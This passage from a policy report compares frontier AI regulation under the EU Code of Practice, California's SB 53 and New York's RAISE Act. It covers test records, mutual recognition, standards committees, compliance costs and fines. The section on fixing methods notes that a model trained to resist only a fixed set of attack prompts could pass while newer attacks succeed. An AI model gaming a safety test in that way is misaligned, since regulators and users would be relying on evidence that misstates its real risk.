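"We consider relevant international standards" gives the public no information, though it would probably satisfy a lenient reader. A better entry would be "We compare our risk scenarios with the twelve risks in NIST's 2024 profile once a year, and add loss of control, which the profile does not list separately." Readers and the attorney general can check this.

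The developer should name the edition of each standard and say which parts it uses. If it promises to follow "ISO/IEC 42001" and a new edition comes out, it may be unclear which edition the promise covers. A company that has borrowed only a list of risks from NIST should not claim to "comply with" the NIST framework, because the framework has no pass mark.

### One American test result in Brussels

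Suppose an evaluator in Texas ran the 149 campaigns. The Code does not require external evaluators to be European, so the developer can put the result in its Model Report. But the AI Office has no duty to accept it, and "149 campaigns, no successes" would not be enough to judge it by. The evaluator would have to record at least the following:

| Record | Why the AI Office needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version, settings and active filters | To check that European users get the same service |
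| Testers' training, hours, tools and languages | To compare them with the attacker in the risk scenario |
| Every campaign started, including abandoned ones | To check that nobody left out an inconvenient result |
| Scoring rules and the graders' error rate | To correct the result for successes that graders missed |
| Full logs, with a random sample of inputs and outputs | To see what the model did and score it again |
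| Who paid, and who could veto publication | To judge the evaluator's independence |
| Changes to the model or filters since the test | To decide whether the result still applies |

The graders' error rate is easy to overlook. If all 149 attack attempts are graded as failures and the grading is perfect, the attacker's chance of success is below 2%, with 95% confidence. If graders miss a fifth of successful attacks, that limit rises to 2.5%, and a developer that promised to stay below 2% no longer has enough evidence that it did.

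Language could matter more. If all the testers wrote in English, the result would be weak evidence of whether the filter catches the same questions in Polish or Greek. The evaluator could add campaigns in other languages, but it would need separate results for each one, because pooling them could hide a serious weakness in a language that only a few testers used.

The logs may be the hardest item to send because they could contain dangerous biological information, and an American government evaluator might have to classify some of them. The AI Office's staff could instead read the logs in a secure room and score a random sample themselves. This would take much less work than repeating 40-hour campaigns. It would reveal careless grading, but not whether the testers were skilled.

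### Should regulators accept each other's tests?

Under mutual recognition, authorities would agree in advance to accept results from each other's approved evaluators. If three authorities each required their own set of 149 campaigns, the developer would need almost 18,000 hours of work from evaluators with scarce skills, who would spend many of those hours repeating the same test instead of looking for different weaknesses.

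The EU already has agreements of this kind with the United States and other countries for products such as telecommunications equipment. Article 39 of the AI Act also allows foreign bodies to assess high-risk AI systems if their country has an agreement with the EU, but it does not cover evaluators of general-purpose models. SB 53 has a narrower provision that allows California to let developers follow a suitable federal rule for incident reports instead of its own.

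However, repeated tests are more likely to catch a flaw if the teams work independently. If each of two teams has a 20% chance of missing a flaw, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is 4%. If the second authority accepts the first team's result instead of testing again, the chance stays at 20%. Developers could also take their models to the country with the most lenient evaluators, and every other member of the agreement would have to accept the result.

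Authorities could avoid much of this by recognising measurements but not the conclusions drawn from them. The AI Office might accept that 149 attacks failed and still decide that a 2% risk is too high, or that the testers were less skilled than the attackers it worries about. It could also repeat a few of the most important tests. Such a limited agreement would save less money, but it is realistic while countries disagree about how much risk to accept.

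### Who sits on the committees

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the AI standards work. It wanted the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes to be published, and consultants to disclose their clients.

The European Commission replied that companies are the main users of standards and have the technical knowledge to write them. It also cited a survey by JTC 21's own inclusiveness group, in which more than half of the experts came from civil society, public authorities or academia, or were independent. The survey is weak evidence against the complaint, because the share of experts in each group does not show who writes the drafts, and an "independent" expert may have clients in the industry. The Commission had no official statistics to check the survey against, because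 the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

The complaint's claim of dominance is hard to prove for the same reason. Some outsiders have influence. An association representing small businesses runs the working group responsible for the risk management and quality management standards, and consumer experts sit in every working group. But the EU gives the four official groups for consumers, small businesses, trade unions and the environment a combined total of only about €4.2 million a year, which has to cover standards on every subject. A large AI company could easily spend more than that on AI standards alone.

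On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open.

Secrecy will matter more if the committees start writing standards for frontier models. Few people outside the leading companies have tested these models in depth, so those companies would supply much of the expertise. They could then be legally presumed compliant for following standards they helped write. Publishing who proposed and opposed each requirement would let outsiders check for self-interest without excluding the people who know most.

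### When to fix a method

A standard adopted too early can do more harm than no standard. If a harmonised standard required testing with a fixed set of attack prompts, a model trained to resist only those prompts would keep the presumption of conformity even if newer attacks succeeded. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a standard's citation after the European Parliament or a member state objects, but someone must first notice the problem and persuade the Commission to act.

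Waiting for mature methods also means that, until there is a standard, every developer designs its own tests and the AI Office has to work out from scratch what each result means. The committees could begin with the parts least likely to go out of date: definitions, the format of test records, how to report failed attempts, and how to calculate confidence limits. An evaluator in Texas could then produce a file that the AI Office could interpret, even if both expect to test with different attacks next year.

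## What compliance costs, and for whom

Until standards specify how to test a model, each developer has to pay to design its own tests as well as run them. No company appears to have published what it spends on complying with the Code, SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and no government appears to have estimated developers' costs under the final versions of these rules. The available figures mostly concern earlier drafts, other kinds of AI, or single expenses such as an audit. They are good enough to estimate roughly how large the costs are and which developers would find them significant.

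### What the rules add

| Part of the burden | What leading developers already did | What the rules add |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Safety research, testing, frameworks, system cards | Model Reports, tier forecasts, regular summaries for regulators |
| Data records | Dataset lists, filtering code | Training-content summaries, domain rankings, opt-out records |
| Evaluation compute | Tests before major releases | Retests after updates, samples for the AI Office |
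| Outside evaluators | Tests by partners they chose | In the EU, tests for each systemic risk, with two exceptions |
| Security | Protection of weights, which are valuable anyway | A stated Security Goal, frequent attack exercises |
| Legal review | Contracts, privacy, copyright | Several laws with different definitions and deadlines |
| Delayed releases | Internal launch reviews | Waiting for outside tests or unfinished documents |
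| Disclosure of secrets | Selected results in system cards | Crawled domains, more detail on risks and safeguards |

The middle column is long because legislators copied much of it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine frontier AI frameworks and finds that modest American bills mirroring industry practice became law while the heaviest ones failed. A developer that already had a safety team in 2024 therefore shouldn't count the team's whole salary bill as a cost of the law. But the law also stops developers from quietly dropping the work when money is short, and for a developer that would have done so, the full salary bill is a cost of the law.

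Records are cheap if the developer keeps them from the start. If the example model's 20 trillion training tokens came from documents of 1,000 tokens each, there were 20 billion documents. A 200-byte record of each document's origin would take up 4 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. The engineers' time is more expensive, especially if they have to reconstruct the records later.

The computing needed for evaluations is also a small expense for a rich developer. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one research project spent about $40,000 to test nine models once each on nine benchmarks for AI agents. Running the tests eight times, to see how much the results vary, would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 per model. The article calls evaluation a "rounding error" for models that cost $50 million to $100 million to train. The expense is a much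 bigger problem for universities and journalists who want to check those models. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that thoroughly evaluating AI capabilities costs millions of dollars a year.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates the cost of outside audits "with very high uncertainty". The lightest kind, which takes a few weeks to a few months, might cost $300,000 to $600,000. A deeper audit might cost $1 million or more, and one with continuous access and specialised technical checks might cost several million dollars a year.

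No good public figure exists for the cost of security. One test at the strength of the Code's Security Goal, with ten people attacking a developer's systems for three months, would take 2.5 person-years, or $1 million at $400,000 per person-year. Rebuilding those systems to withstand the attack could cost far more, but a developer has commercial reasons to protect its weights anyway.

Delay could be the largest cost. If a new model would bring in $1 billion a year, releasing it four weeks late postpones or loses about $77 million in revenue. The Code doesn't make developers wait for official approval, so they can avoid most of this delay by booking evaluators before training ends. The cost of revealing secrets is harder to estimate because it depends on what competitors do with them. Both state laws let developers redact trade secrets if they justify each redaction and keep the unredacted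 text for five years.

### Estimates for Europe

The most detailed costing of duties for general-purpose models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). It put compliance at between 0.07% of total investment for a model trained with 10^26 operations and 1.34% for one trained with 10^24. For a model at 10^25, the EU's present threshold, the bill came to about €980,000:

- €483,000 for five extra staff for four months of internal evaluation;
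- €138,000 for outside evaluation, including the chance of having to repeat it;
- €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system.

The Future Society, which was arguing for stricter rules, estimated the cost of complying with a European Parliament draft two years before the Code existed. Some of its assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries, raised the estimate and so favored opponents of stricter rules. But its allowance for outside evaluation, ten expert-days of work per month of evaluation, now looks far too low. The 149 attack campaigns in the example developer's safety case are one test of one risk, and they take nearly 6,000 hours. At $100 an hour, they would cost almost $600,000, roughly four times the allowance.

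The percentages also depend on what the compliance cost is divided by. The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips and other hardware, about €192 million for the 10^25 model, although a developer can reuse them for its next model. At the chip speed assumed earlier in the report, renting enough computing for a 10^25 run would cost about $8 million at $1.50 per chip-hour, or $14 million at $2.50. The same €980,000 would be roughly a tenth of that rental cost, instead of 0.42% of the investment.

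Two other European estimates are often quoted without their context. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats estimates that complying with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's cost, and could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. Neither estimate is about frontier models. For a model that cost $1 billion, 17% would be $170 million, while €400,000 would be about 0.05% of the total, so applying these figures to frontier models can make compliance look either very expensive or trivial.

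### Estimates for the American states

In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations estimated that the state justice department would need about $2 million a year, mainly for eight staff. The committee gave no figure for developers, and it was analysing a version of the bill that still included audits.

In New York, large frontier developers will pay the regulator's costs as well as their own. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act divides the cost of administering it among them pro rata. If the state spent $2 million a year and ten companies split it equally, each would pay $200,000.

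In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, used chatbots to estimate how long a developer would need to comply with the RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At $400,000 for a 2,080-hour working year, the first year would cost between $206,000 and $540,000. The estimates were based on a version of the act with mandatory audits, which New York has since replaced, and nobody has checked them against a real company's timesheets.

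Official estimates may be no better. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) describes a federal proposal to make developers of advanced models report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours of work a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each if all 15 had to report. Three industry groups objected that this was much too low. They may have been right, but they had an interest in a high estimate. Rinehart cites a federal watchdog's review that found one paperwork estimate was as much as $270 million too low and another was more than 12 million hours too high.

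### The $600 billion claim

A far larger figure in the American debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates that the federal government would gain about $600 billion by 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws. This figure covers public savings and tax revenue, so it is almost no help in estimating what a developer spends on compliance.

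About $39 billion of it comes from cheaper government contracts. Wagener starts with $1.3 trillion in federal spending on professional services over ten years. He assumes, without giving evidence, that preemption would raise contractors' use of AI by 20%. He multiplies this by a 15% productivity gain reported in CCIA's own research to get a 3% saving.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener takes a forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a university research group, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, and assumes that the government collects 17.3% of the increase. But Penn Wharton was forecasting the effect of AI, and CCIA credits the entire gain to preemption, which assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years under state laws. CCIA itself claims only that state laws would slow adoption significantly.

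If preemption increased AI's contribution to GDP by 20%, the figure Wagener uses for contractors, the tax gain would fall from $561 billion to $112 billion, and the total to about $151 billion. If the increase were 2%, the total would be about $15 billion.

Penn Wharton's own budget estimate is also hard to reconcile with the claim. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the group thought it premature to project AI's effect on the federal budget, but suggested that AI could reduce deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years. That estimate covers all AI use, yet it is smaller than the tax gain CCIA attributes to preemption alone.

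Six months earlier, Wagener had estimated a maximum of $269 billion in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), using a different growth forecast and a higher productivity gain. No change in state law explains why the total then more than doubled. The later paper also counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, using a list from July of that year, before SB 53 was signed in California and the RAISE Act in New York.

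### A worked budget

The illustrative budget below uses invented inputs. In the central case, a developer spends $12 million a year on 30 compliance staff at $400,000 each and $4 million on eight outside evaluations at $500,000 each, for a total of $16 million. The last two columns compare that cost with two annual training budgets.

| Case | Staff | Outside evaluations | Yearly cost | Share of $1 billion | Share of $50 million |
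|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 4 at $300,000 | $5.2 million | 0.5% | 10.4% |
| Central | 30 | 8 at $500,000 | $16 million | 1.6% | 32% |
| High | 100 | 12 at $2 million | $64 million | 6.4% | 128% |

The large developer can afford even the high case. If it would have employed 20 of the 30 people and bought half of the evaluations without any law, the rules add only $6 million in the central case, or 0.6% of its training budget. For the small developer, compliance would take about a third of the training budget in the central case and cost more than the training itself in the high case.

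A small developer can cross the EU's compute threshold. At $1.50 per chip-hour, $50 million buys about 6 × 10^25 operations, six times that threshold. This is still below the American threshold of 10^26, so the developer would have no obligations under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

### Newcomers, open developers and fine-tuners

Critics of regulation argue that costs like these protect companies that are already large. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) cites earlier work for the view that compliance costs can reinforce concentration. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) sceptically describes the version of the argument that start-ups favour, in which a company that depends on venture capital has to choose between complying and surviving.

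The revenue test in the American laws largely answers this objection. Only companies with revenue above $500 million have the full set of duties, so the central budget would take at most 3.2% of their revenue. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill, recommends thresholds partly because they spare some companies burdensome duties. California's legislators went further, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was under discussion, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

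The objection is stronger in Europe, where the systemic-risk duties apply regardless of revenue and training a model with 10^25 operations keeps getting cheaper. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage thought the most intensive requirements were mostly feasible "for big companies", which leaves open how smaller companies would fare.

A newcomer whose model is well behind the leaders can cut its compliance costs by using the Code's exceptions for outside evaluation and security. With ten staff and no outside evaluators, it would spend $4 million a year on compliance, or 8% of the $50 million budget. Contesting the systemic-risk label also costs money, and the obligations still apply until the Commission agrees.

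*SB 53 FAQs*, written when the revenue threshold was still $100 million, explains that a large developer has the same duties whether or not it publishes its model's weights, and that small developers fall below the thresholds. In the EU, the developer of an open systemic-risk model has to pay for the same risk assessment as its competitors but may earn nothing from access to the model. It also can't filter or monitor what users do with their own copies. If a safeguard fails after release, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't recall the old one. It therefore needs stronger evidence before release, which is more expensive to produce.

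Companies that fine-tune other developers' models avoid most compliance costs. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that a company that only uses, hosts or builds on others' models is not a frontier developer under the RAISE Act, and few fine-tuners meet the EU's one-third test. They may still have to publish data documentation under California's AB 2013. Higher prices from their suppliers are unlikely to hurt them, because a developer with $20 billion in revenue could recover the whole central budget by raising its prices 0.08%.

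The small teams behind Apertus and Pleias published some of the best-rated training-content summaries, ahead of companies with far more money. This is good evidence that a well-organised team can afford data disclosure, but we can learn little from it about the cost of safety work. By the standard formula, training the largest Apertus model took fewer than 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so its developers did not need a safety framework or a Model Report.

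### When a fine is cheaper than complying

A company with $20 billion in annual turnover could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, enough to cover the central budget of $16 million a year for more than 37 years. If the company cared only about money, that spending would be worthwhile as long as ignoring the rules raised its yearly chance of the maximum fine by more than about 2.7 percentage points. It might reasonably put the chance lower, because the Commission can impose much less than the maximum and had not announced any such fine by early December 2026. It would also have to consider losing access to the EU market.

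SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation creates a much weaker incentive. Matching the central budget would take 16 maximum penalties, or six in New York, where later violations cost up to $3 million each. But most of that budget pays for the EU's requirements. The work that only SB 53 requires might cost $500,000, for example. A company that cared only about the penalty would then do the work if it expected a more than 50% chance of paying $1 million for skipping it.

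Both states considered higher penalties before choosing these low figures. California cut its maximum from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The version of the RAISE Act that Rinehart described in June 2025 set penalties at 5% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 15% for later ones. For a model with $1 billion in computing costs, those penalties would have been $50 million and $150 million.

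New York's penalty for failing to file a disclosure statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than the cost of one employee in the illustration. The fine alone would not deter a developer of this size, but the Act also bars large frontier developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement.

In the EU, fines could be harshest for small companies. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined three-quarters of that. Such a fine is unlikely for a missing form, because the amount depends partly on how serious the violation is.

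### How the burden compares with other industries

Supporters of the rules point out that frontier developers face lighter regulation than other companies whose products could kill people. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, and an aircraft manufacturer has to get each new design certified. A developer can release a systemic-risk model the same day it gives the AI Office access to its report. The Assembly committee called SB 53 "very light-touch" because the bill prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose.

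The comparison with medicines and aircraft is fair as far as the legal burden goes, but it doesn't settle how heavy that burden should be, because regulators of those products have decades of evidence about how they fail and so have a better idea of which checks are worth paying for. Those industries also have high barriers to entry, which critics fear AI will have too.

### Does paperwork crowd out safety work?

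Rinehart argues that the original RAISE Act risked putting compliance ahead of safety. He asks, for example, why a developer with effective safety protocols should have to keep testing records for five years. One answer is that old records can reveal incidents the developer missed, as Anthropic's stored transcripts did.

The worry that paperwork will take specialists away from other work is still reasonable, because spending more can't quickly increase the number of people who understand both biological weapons and language models. If ten such specialists spend a fifth of their time filling in forms, the company loses the equivalent of two of them. No study appears to have measured how often this happens. The loss is probably greatest when specialists rewrite the same facts for several authorities, and smallest when preparing a document leads them to run a test they would otherwise have skipped.

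Developers can give the rewriting to lawyers and technical writers, and increasingly to AI. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that companies will have little choice but to automate compliance, because people cannot check fast-changing AI systems by hand. Automation would make documents cheaper to produce, but regulators would have more of them to read, and a specialist would still have to confirm that each one is accurate.
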